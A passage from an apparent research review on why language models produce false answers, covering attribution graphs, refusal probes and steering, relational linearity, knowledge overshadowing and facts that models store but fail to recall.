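Lindsey and colleagues did not measure how much any of these features overlap. They mention superposition as a reason to study features instead of individual neurons, not as a cause of the false answer.

This account explains the error without interference. The model correctly recognised Karpathy, so it didn't mistake an unfamiliar name for a familiar one. Its mistake was to treat familiarity with a person as knowledge of that person's papers. A model with a separate dimension for every feature would make the same mistake if training had connected its features in this way. The Polish models that invented achievements for Robert Lewandowski also recognised the name correctly, but they almost never declined to answer. Claude can decline, but its familiarity with Karpathy's name suppressed that response.

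Interference might still have affected which paper the model named. Karpathy did co-write another paper with "ImageNet" in its title. If the model had stored that fact, the more famous title could have overridden it, which would be mixing at readout. If it hadn't, the famous title was a good guess for a deep learning researcher. Asking the model to pick Karpathy's papers from a list would help separate these possibilities, although the model might also pick correctly by elimination.

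Structural overlap might also have helped activate the "known answer" features. A model can usually answer questions about people it knows well, so "known entity" and "known answer" should often be active together. If Claude places such correlated features close together, as the toy networks did, recognising a person could increase the activation of "known answer" even when the particular fact is missing. This is speculation, but attribution graphs could help test it. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the strength of a connection depends on how well the direction one feature writes matches the direction the next one reads, after any changes made by attention. Researchers could therefore calculate how much of the input to the "known answer" features came from Karpathy's own features and how much from others that merely overlap.

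The usual way of cleaning up such connections would hide the relevant ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming games, in an 18-layer model, came from features with no clear relation to games. They treat these as interference. To filter them out, they multiply the connection from feature i to feature j by

E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is the average over many texts. This is the typical activation of i when j is active, so connections between features that rarely occur together shrink towards zero. But a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time as it. The filter would therefore tend to remove the connection from "known answer" to "can't answer", along with the interference.

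### Limits of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes and call them existence proofs. The Karpathy question shows that Claude can make this kind of error, but not what share of its false answers arise this way.

The imitation's reconstruction error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was about 22%. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so its graphs can't show when a feature acts by changing what the model attends to. This could matter here because recognition signals in Gemma changed how much later attention heads drew from a name.

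False answers pose a further difficulty because the graphs normally show only active features, and the important fact in a confabulation may be that the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers knew to look for those features because they had compared the Jordan and Batkin prompts, and could easily have missed them otherwise.

The interventions are also a fairly coarse test. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several layers, and used the one with the largest effect. Their predictions were reasonably accurate for effects a few layers later but much less accurate over many layers.

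### ConfabQA and Qwen3-1.7B

If Claude declines by default, it confabulates when something wrongly switches off the refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a different arrangement in the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

Kazei compiled ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some are about well-known facts, and others are about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars. The rest are about events after the training data was supposed to end.

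| Questions | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known (143) | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure (153) | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff (488) | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen gave 156 wrong answers about events before the cutoff and never declined one of those questions. Nearly all the questions about later events name a year, so its refusals seem to depend more on the date in the question than on whether it has learned the answer.

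A probe could exploit the same clue, predicting refusals accurately just because the activations contain the year. Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers given only the question's wording, topic or category. The probes used the model's activations just before its first token to predict whether it would decline or give a wrong answer. They beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the lead was 2.2 points, within the variation between test splits.

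It was harder to predict whether Qwen's answer would be correct, and the probe's 2.4-point lead was also within normal variation. The state before the first token therefore contained information about whether Qwen would decline, but little about whether it would be right beyond what could already be predicted from the question.

### Steering the first word

Kazei then steered Qwen along the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers, applying the change only once, at the last token of the prompt. Steering strength is given as a multiple of the typical length of the vector being changed. Each group contained 30 questions.

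| Original answer | Outcome | Away from refusal (−1.2) | No push | Towards refusal (+0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong | Declines | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Declined | Declines | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Declined | Gives a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Gives the correct answer | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Qwen's refusals usually begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Pushing its activations towards refusal made nearly all the wrong answers start in a similar way, but most still went on to give a false answer. Forcing the model to begin with a refusal's opening words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. The direction seems to control only the opening, after which the model continues the text as it usually would.

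Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. The strongest steering vector turned 87% of its wrong answers into refusals, but it was many times longer than the vector it changed. Steering vectors at most as long as the vector they changed turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions.

Removing Qwen's refusals almost never revealed a correct answer. The declined questions were all about events after the training cutoff, where the model usually had no fact to recall, so this result is only weak evidence for a knowledge gap over a recall failure. Obscure facts from before the cutoff would be a better test, but Qwen never declines questions about those, so there is no refusal to remove. Researchers would have to weaken competing facts instead.

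Kazei also looked for a feature that marks confabulation. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features contained one that promotes the word "as". It was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers, and steering with it alone changed the most likely first token to one that opens a refusal for all 30 questions tested. No feature played a similar role for wrong answers. The features most associated with them responded to topics, phrasing and answer format. Kazei concludes that confabulation in Qwen behaves like an ordinary attempt to answer a question without the necessary fact.

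The search used only one autoencoder, at one layer. The autoencoder was trained on the base model and explained only about half the variance in the chat model's activations. More importantly, finding no confabulation feature isn't evidence against mixing at readout. Interference comes from whichever facts overlap with the one in the question, so even if it caused most false answers, we wouldn't expect them all to share a single feature.

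### Refusing or answering by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline by default, which in terms of the threshold from the Gemma experiments means that it needs a strong familiarity signal before it will answer. Qwen3-1.7B appears to answer by default unless a signal stops it.

Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude, but Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that Gemma answers unless something marks a name as unknown. Kazei also groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude, because it declined 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it didn't answer correctly. But a model that answers by default would do the same if it had a sensitive signal for unfamiliar topics. Steering could distinguish the two, but the Llama experiment included only 12 wrong answers, and the vectors added to the model's state were about eight times the state's normal length.

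Post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, probably sets much of this default. Claude's guess about Batkin without chat formatting suggests that the tendency to guess comes from learning to predict text, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute the refusals to later fine-tuning. To teach Llama 3 to refuse, its developers looked for questions that it answered confidently but wrongly, and generated refusals for it to learn from. Kazei found no equivalent stage in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma, although Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions examples that encourage refusals.

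This difference in training may explain why Llama 3.2 3B declined to answer 62.9% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, while Qwen3-1.7B declined only 1.7% of the time. Llama's activations also contained more information about whether its answer would be correct. The probe beat the question-based classifiers by 24.9 points in Llama and 4.4 in Qwen. Most of the probe's lead in Llama remained when Kazei removed the refusals, so the probe wasn't just detecting that the model was about to decline. Model size doesn't seem to explain the larger lead in Llama, because the lead was only 5.8 points in Qwen3-4B, which is larger than Llama 3.2 3B.

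But Llama and Qwen differ in their original training data and design as well as their post-training. A cleaner experiment would give the same base model two kinds of post-training, one with refusals for questions it gets wrong and one without. If the version trained with refusals confabulated much less, but the overlap between stored facts was about the same in both, overlap could not explain the difference. Rewards that favour answering could instead make the model more likely to answer by default.

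Kazei's results come from four models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. An automated check of ConfabQA's 400 unverified questions also flagged 22 with a wrong answer key or a false premise and 43 that were ambiguous. These errors can make a correct answer count as wrong but can't turn an answer into a refusal, so they matter less for the probes that predict refusals. Qwen3-1.7B graded the answers itself, though a stricter grader with web access mostly agreed with it.

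### Unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B

A model can also contain a clear signal that a question has no known answer and still try to answer it. Llama 3.1 8B did this on SelfAware, a public set of 3,369 questions, about a thousand of which have no known answer, such as predictions, hypotheticals and matters of opinion. A probe on the model's 15th layer separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to the signal the probe detected.

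The probe's accuracy probably overstates how well the model represents its own limits. Questions about the future or opinions are worded differently from trivia questions, so a classifier that saw only the text might also tell them apart, and the probe was not compared with one. Answering an opinion question also differs from inventing a fact. The Llama 3 training described above would mainly have taught the model to decline factual questions it gets wrong, which might explain why it so often answers questions about the future or opinions.

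The unanswerable questions that Llama answered lay slightly further from the answerable side of the signal than the ones it declined, with average readings of −1.82 and −1.47 respectively (negative values mean unanswerable). If interference between overlapping features had made these questions look answerable, the answered ones should have been closer to the answerable side, so a noisy reading of this signal doesn't explain the replies. Llama may use another direction to determine whether to decline, and only steering could show whether interference affects that direction.

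## Invented entities and dominant associations

Whether a model declines a question about an unfamiliar name depends partly on what the question asks. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four small chat models about made-up people, companies and places. The models invented answers to some kinds of question far more often than others. (This team is separate from the one behind *Adversarial Concept Search*.)

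### One map for a whole relation

In some relations, such as the one between landmarks and their countries, a single rule turns almost any subject's vector into roughly the right answer's vector. The rule consists of a matrix W and a constant vector b:

ô = Ws + b

Here s is the subject's vector and ô is the predicted vector for the answer. Researchers call a relation linear if one such map works well for most of its subjects.

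Lu and colleagues fitted a map for each relation using three-quarters of a set of real facts, then tested it on the rest. They took the subject vectors from a middle layer and the answer vectors from a late one. With o as the true answer's vector, the score is

linearity = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

If the prediction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true answer, and the subject's own vector has a cosine of 0.1 with it, that fact contributes 0.8. In the published examples, the relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, and the relation between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62.

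A relation could score well even if its map didn't capture individual facts. The fitting method makes the map turn the average subject into the average answer, which is already near the right one if all the answers lie close together. But the maps seem to capture more than the average answer. When the researchers fitted similar maps to predict the model's state just before it answers, the maps led to the same first token as the full model in 53–56% of cases. Always choosing the relation's most common token would have matched in about 20%.

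### Tedoso Hall and Dalete Systems

The test set, SyntHal, has 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each. An automated search found possible real matches for only five of the 3,000 questions. The models were prompted to answer with a single short phrase, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply gave a specific answer. Since the subjects don't exist, every specific answer counted as an invention.

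A model answered "United States" when asked "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" A model answered "Golan Vekstein", a name it had made up, when asked for the chief executive of Dalete Systems. Lu and colleagues suggest that the first kind of question is easier to answer without knowledge. Even if the vector for Tedoso Hall encodes only that it is a building, the map for countries can send it to a region of the space that contains countries, and the model can name one. This doesn't work for chief executives, because nearly every company has a different one. The average of their vectors doesn't correspond to any one person, so the model has to invent a name or decline to answer.

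The results fit this idea. In all four models, relations with higher linearity drew more invented answers:

| Model | Invented answers | Correlation with linearity | Invented answers without the short-phrase instruction | Invented answers when told to admit not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 26.7% | 3.9% |
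| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 27.2% | 0% |

Linearity accounts for about a third of the variation between relations in Llama and about 70% in Mistral. The correlation remained after the short-phrase instruction was removed in every model except Llama, which then produced too few invented answers to measure a correlation.

The last column shows how much the rate of invention depends on the threshold for answering. A prompt that told the models to say "I don't know" unless they knew the answer almost eliminated the inventions, without changing the models' weights or the directions of their stored features. A model that declined every question would score zero, so this result doesn't show how well the models can tell real names from invented ones.

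### Few answers or a linear map

Models may guess more often for some relations simply because the invented subjects look more real. Lu and colleagues had a model rate the names for this and other qualities, and also measured question length. The link between linearity and guessing held after controlling for each of these, with partial correlations of 0.67 to 0.70.

The number of possible answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. If most answers come from a short list, a map may fit the relation more easily, and a model with no map can still guess from the list. The researchers measured the spread of the real answers in six ways, and linearity remained a significant predictor with five of them. The exception was the effective number of answers, which gives rare answers less weight. Together with model identity, it explained 61% of the variation in invented answers. Adding linearity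 raised this to 65%, which was not a statistically significant gain. These tests also treat 60 results as independent, although they come from the same 15 relations in four models, so even the significant results are less certain than they look.

Lu and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for the causal mechanism. They fitted the maps to real subjects and did not check whether the same map turns the vector for Tedoso Hall into the answer the model gave. They could test the mechanism by changing only the part of that vector that the map uses and seeing whether the model names a different country.

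If the mechanism is right, it doesn't require superposition. A model with a separate dimension for every feature could also learn one map from landmarks to countries, and that map would be useful. Among the questions about real subjects that the models answered, they were more often right when the relation was more linear. Larger models, which have more room for separate features, don't seem to invent fewer answers either. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model invented answers to 48% of the SyntHal questions, compared with 64% and 68% for the versions with 24 and 123 billion parameters. The three models differ in training as well as size, so this is only weak evidence against accidental overlap as the cause.

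### Knowledge overshadowing

Some errors occur when a model follows a common association and ignores part of the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When they asked the open model OLMo 7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones, so the model may simply have had little relevant text to learn from.

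Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem with a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned models on invented facts in which two groups of questions shared most of their wording but had different answers. One group was 10 to 100 times as common as the other. They divided the rate at which a model gave the common answer to the rare question by the rate at which it gave that answer to the common question, where it was correct.

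For questions about where an event happened, this ratio rose from 51% to 74% in Llama 2 7B as the imbalance grew from 10:1 to 100:1. In the much smaller Pythia-410M, it rose from 30% to 60%. The training statements were all consistent with one another and included the rare facts, so neither false nor missing data explains the errors. The models might still have failed to learn some of the rare facts.

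In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the team trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens and found that the ratio R grew with the logarithm of three quantities. For the imbalance P, the law is

R = α log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in imbalance therefore adds the same number of percentage points. The same form holds for model size and for relative length, which is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" separates the question from one about any famous North Korean, so the relative length is 7. One model completed this prompt with "Kim Jong Un".

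The law predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%, or about 4 percentage points on a rate of 50%. But it can't hold at every ratio, because Llama 2 7B had already reached an error rate of 100% at an imbalance of 100:1 on the random sequences in the 2024 study.

The effect of model size is surprising if accidental overlap causes these errors, because larger models are usually wider and should have less overlap. Larger models also recalled more references in Smith and colleagues' test. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*. They tracked the errors throughout training in four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each model, the error rate rose to nearly 100% and then fell. The larger models started making these errors sooner but also recovered faster,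 so whether size helps or harms depends on when training stops.

Huang and colleagues trace this pattern to the training loss. At first, common facts account for most of the loss, so training mainly improves the model's answers about them. As these errors shrink, rare facts make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and the model starts to learn the words that distinguish them.

### Recovering the overshadowed answer

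Zhang and colleagues also tested a decoding method, CoDA, that can recover some of the right answers without further training. It removes words from the question one at a time to find a word the model is neglecting. It then scores each candidate answer y by how much that word raises its probability:

score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question without the word)

Suppose "Kim Jong Un" has a probability of 40% without the word "singer" and 30% with it, while a real singer has 0.5% without the word and 5% with it. Ordinary decoding chooses Kim Jong Un. CoDA compares the ratio of the second probability to the first, which is 0.75 for Kim Jong Un and 10 for the singer, and chooses the singer.

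CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B's chat version from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about the timing of events in the team's own test set. The model must therefore have had some information about many of the answers it got wrong. As in mixing at readout, a competing answer outscored the right one. But CoDA adjusts the output probabilities, so it would help against any strong prior, whether or not the facts overlap inside the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to competition between representations, but leave the study of those representations to future work.

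### Confusing two similar scientists

Larger models also choose wrongly between competing associations. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. They asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 which of the two named scientists matched each description. They also asked the models about the decisive fact separately for each scientist.

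With little reasoning, Claude answered both of these separate questions correctly for 76% of the descriptions, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. More reasoning cut this to 2.6%. Across all models and settings, overall error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and adding both scientists' profiles to the prompt reduced them to at most 3.4%.

In Hu and colleagues' theory, a model follows the more frequent association. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain their results, because all the models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Famous scientists may be easier to rule out because the models have more information about them. Hu and colleagues suggest that the competition comes from particular associations, such as one between a person and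 an award, rather than from fame.

Similarity between the scientists could also have caused the confusion, as the interference account predicts. But the researchers chose only pairs with similar profiles, so they had no dissimilar pairs for comparison, and they could not measure overlap inside the models. Repeating the test on an open model, with pairs whose internal representations have a wide range of cosine similarities, would show whether the most similar pairs cause the most errors.

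### Measurements of internal competition

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) looked for this competition in a model's activations. They describe a model that confuses the less famous Elon Ganor with Elon Musk because "Elon" and "tech" together are strongly associated with Musk. For each prompt, they divided the estimated strength of the pathways that support the correct reading by the strength of all active pathways. The average score had a correlation of −0.863 with the hallucination rate.

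That correlation is less informative than it looks. The researchers have to know the right answer to label the correct pathways, and the strengths of those pathways help determine the output. A low score therefore means little more than that the model favours a wrong answer. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the pathways.

*Ghost Tracks*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses sparse autoencoders to follow competing features from layer to layer. One feature tended to dominate when the output was correct, while several competed without any one dominating when it was false. A detector based on this pattern scored 0.903 on Phi-2, 0.722 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.650 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 0.5 is chance. The evidence is correlational, and several weak features might also compete when a model has no information about the question and has to guess.

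In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's SAE features into 270 clusters and named each after its apparent function. When Gemma 2 2B gave false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, clusters for recalling celebrities and countries were more active and one for checking facts was less active. But on ordinary factual questions, the cluster for countries was more active when the answer was true. Detectors combining such differences scored 0.681 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.840 in the 9B version. Adjusting the clusters improved accuracy on three benchmarks.

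The two patterns suggest that false answers don't all have the same cause. But activity in a cluster doesn't show how much its directions overlap with others, and the cluster names are interpretations. None of these three studies shows that overlapping directions caused the competition it measured.

### Answers that depend on the subject

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) estimated how many wrong answers rely on associations with the subject of the question. A model might say, for example, that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. They asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual questions, then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the wrong answer as associated with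 the subject.

Of the 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 (16%) met this test. The other 7,381 depended less on the subject, as when a model with no information about a person gives Portland as her birthplace. Associated errors rose from 1% of all answers for the least popular subjects to 14% for the most popular, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%.

The threshold is strict, since many correct answers must also fall below their own average. But the result suggests that interference in the subject's vector is not the main cause of most of these errors. If an overlapping fact in that vector determined the answer, blocking the model's access to the vector should change the output considerably. Many of the unassociated errors look more like the guess about Tedoso Hall, where the relation alone suggests an answer.

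"Associated" here means only that the answer depends on the subject's name. If the vector for Obama happened to overlap with that of an unrelated person and the model gave that person's birthplace, the answer would also count as associated. To distinguish this kind of interference from a real association, researchers would have to check what connects each wrong answer to the subject.

### Related and unrelated intrusions

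Accidental overlap between features should bring unrelated material into answers, but a question usually limits what kind of answer a model gives. If a question asks for a country, the unrelated material would therefore probably be an arbitrary country, not an arbitrary word. Lu and colleagues found that 80.9% of 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects were at least plausible for the relation. This doesn't rule out accidental overlap, because an arbitrary country would also count as plausible.

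The errors these studies document are mostly common guesses or answers that fit a related subject. The United States is a common answer to questions about countries, and Musk shares a first name and an industry with Ganor. When asked who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. Researchers picked these examples to illustrate their theories, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur. The overshadowing experiments are more systematic. When one question was 100 times as common as a similarly worded one, the models usually answered the rare question with the common one's answer.

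A model with ample dimensions might make the same errors. If every word has its own dimension, so that no two words overlap, and a prompt is the average of its words' vectors, then two seven-word prompts that differ in one word have a cosine similarity of 6/7, or 0.86. For 100-word prompts, it is 0.99. In the associative memory that Kaplan and colleagues used, training that raises an answer's score for one prompt raises it for the other by nearly as much. A rare question that shares most of its words with a common one would therefore tend to get the common question's answer, even without superposition, and the tendency would grow with prompt length. The model can avoid the error by giving more weight to the word that differs.

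This can fairly be called interference, because overlap between two inputs changes the answer to one of them. The fine-tuning experiments with invented places are good evidence for this kind of effect. But the overlap is structural, so adding dimensions would not remove it.

The advocate can also argue that a shortage of space makes structural overlap worse. The representations of the months overlapped less in Prieto and colleagues' wider networks, and a wider language model might likewise keep its representations of Ganor and Musk further apart. Huang and colleagues' larger models recovered faster, which fits this view, but larger models also differ in depth and learn faster in general.

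An error related to the correct answer could still come from interference. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* describes false memories, created by interference, that can look like meaningful combinations of real facts. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay increased overshadowing, and Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay encouraged related features to overlap in their networks. This suggests a link between overshadowing and overlap, but nobody has measured both in the same model.

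Researchers could separate these possibilities by training models of several widths on the same imbalanced facts, from several random starts, and recording every wrong answer. If accidental overlap caused the errors, the wrong answers should differ between starts and become rarer as the models get wider. If the cause was a strong prior or the wording the questions share, the same wrong answers should recur. If related errors recurred across starts but became rarer in wider models, even after each model had trained long enough to recover, that would support the advocate's claim that a shortage of space makes structural overlap worse.

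## Facts that are stored but not produced

Some models in the last section gave a wrong answer even though they had information about the right one. A knowledge gap can't explain such errors. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common they are in 13 models from Google and OpenAI, from the small Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Separate tests of storage and recall

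Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which the models have probably seen in training. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. They tested whether a model had stored this fact by giving it the article's text up to Paterson's name and asking it to continue. In a second version, the text ended with a question about the bassist. They counted the fact as stored if the model got either version right more than half the time.

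To test recall, the researchers removed the text and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist in different words, and two "reverse" questions named the bassist and asked for the band. A model counted as recalling the fact only if it got all four right more than half the time. The researchers sampled eight answers to each question and ran the recall test with and without reasoning, which is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. They kept reasoning off in the storage test so a model could not work out the answer from other facts.

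| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly | Recall failures as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 58% |
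| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 13% |

In the strongest models tested, missing knowledge explains only 13% of the failures for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for GPT-5.2. With reasoning off, Gemini 3 Pro had stored but failed to recall about 26% of the facts, and had not stored about 2%. Missing knowledge is still the main problem in the smallest models. The scores leave out refusals and partly correct answers, which were rare, so nearly all of these failures are false answers.

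The recall test is stricter than the storage test, because one success out of two is enough for storage, while one failure out of four counts against recall. Using only the direct questions makes the comparison fairer. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered those questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had stored. It therefore had stored but failed to recall about 16% of all the facts, and had not stored about 5%. Recall failures still outnumber knowledge gaps by more than three to one.

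A bigger limitation is that Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that even small models were likely to have stored. The result may not extend to doctoral dissertations or papers with two citations, where missing knowledge could still cause most errors. A model might also guess some answers from the article's text. Repeating the storage test with articles about events after the model's training ended would show how often that happens.

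Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to about 32% in the largest, but the larger models also had many more stored facts to recall. As a share of stored facts, recall failures fell from 91% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 67%, 51% and 41% in the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. This decline is consistent with less interference in wider models, but it is weak evidence because so much else improves with size.

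### Rare facts and reverse questions

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the most-viewed group and 63.3% in the least-viewed group. It therefore fails on rare facts mostly because it doesn't recall what it has stored. Interference would produce this pattern if rare facts had weaker signals, but so would a weak link between the question and the fact.

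A model can fail on reverse questions without any overlap between features. In the associative memory described earlier, storing Paterson as the answer for Love and Money adds this matrix to the weights:

u_Paterson k_bandᵀ

Multiplying the matrix that stores the fact by the band's vector returns Paterson, but multiplying it by Paterson's vector returns zero if the two vectors are perpendicular. A model with a separate dimension for every feature would therefore fail to name the band when given Paterson, unless it had also learned the fact in that direction.

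GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Of the facts that the larger models failed to recall without reasoning, they missed 40–50% only on the reverse questions. Much of the recall problem may therefore have nothing to do with interference.

When the questions were multiple-choice, most models did at least as well on the reverse ones as on the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned the association in both directions. But a model could also answer a reverse question using only the direct association. If "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can retrieve that band's bassist and compare him with the one in the question.

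### Answers that a model recognises but doesn't generate

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored answers in the activations of three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge of a fact as

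K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it was correct. Another came from a linear probe, which read the model's activations after it had processed the question and a proposed answer. The probe gave higher values of K than the best output-based score in all three models. The gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

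One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with BMW's B58 engine. Gemma gave BMW a probability of 76% and Volvo about 1%, and it never generated the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The probe nevertheless ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer. A wrong answer seems to have displaced the correct one, as interference predicts. But the shared name could connect the bus and the engine even in a model with unlimited dimensions, and Gekhman and colleagues did not measure how much their representations overlap.

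In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never generated it. The models never gave a correct answer to 56% of the questions, so this hidden knowledge accounts for about one in six of those failures. In the others, the model may have lacked the fact or the probe may have missed it. The share is much lower than in Calderon and colleagues' strongest models, probably because these models are smaller and the facts more obscure.

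Recognition is also easier than recall, as it was for the authors in Zhong and colleagues' test. A probe might rank the correct answer first because it seems plausible for the subject. To help measure this effect, researchers could add a plausible wrong answer that the model had never generated and count how often the probe ranked it first.

### Recovering facts by reasoning

In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as stored but not directly recalled, compared with less than 20% of those the models had not stored. The models' answers also became more consistently correct across repeated samples, so reasoning did more than add variety to their guesses.

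In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning helps, mainly in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a simpler set, EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the extra computation was useful in itself. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

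The filler contains no information about the answer, so it can't make the question a better cue. It may give the model extra steps to move stored information to where it is needed. The model could also use those steps to suppress competing answers, so the experiment doesn't rule out interference.

Related facts helped more than filler of the same length. Gemini named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave it the listed facts without the answer, and it named Birendra again. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

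A simple version of the interference account does not easily explain this result. In the readout formula, every active item adds interference, and the other kings of Nepal should be among Birendra's closest competitors, so listing them should have made the question harder. The list may have helped because it strongly cued the next king and ruled out the previous ones, which would outweigh any added interference.

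False facts had the opposite effect. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

Training also affects how well models use reasoning for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models did not recall facts as well as they could by default. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, improved their recall. Some recall failures are therefore not a fixed result of having too few dimensions, although this training could also change how features overlap.

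### Greedy decoding and temperature

Decoding offers another way for a model to miss an answer it has stored. If token i has the score zᵢ, the model selects it with probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose the correct token scores 2 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the model picks a wrong token about 33% of the time. At 0.5, it does so 13% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

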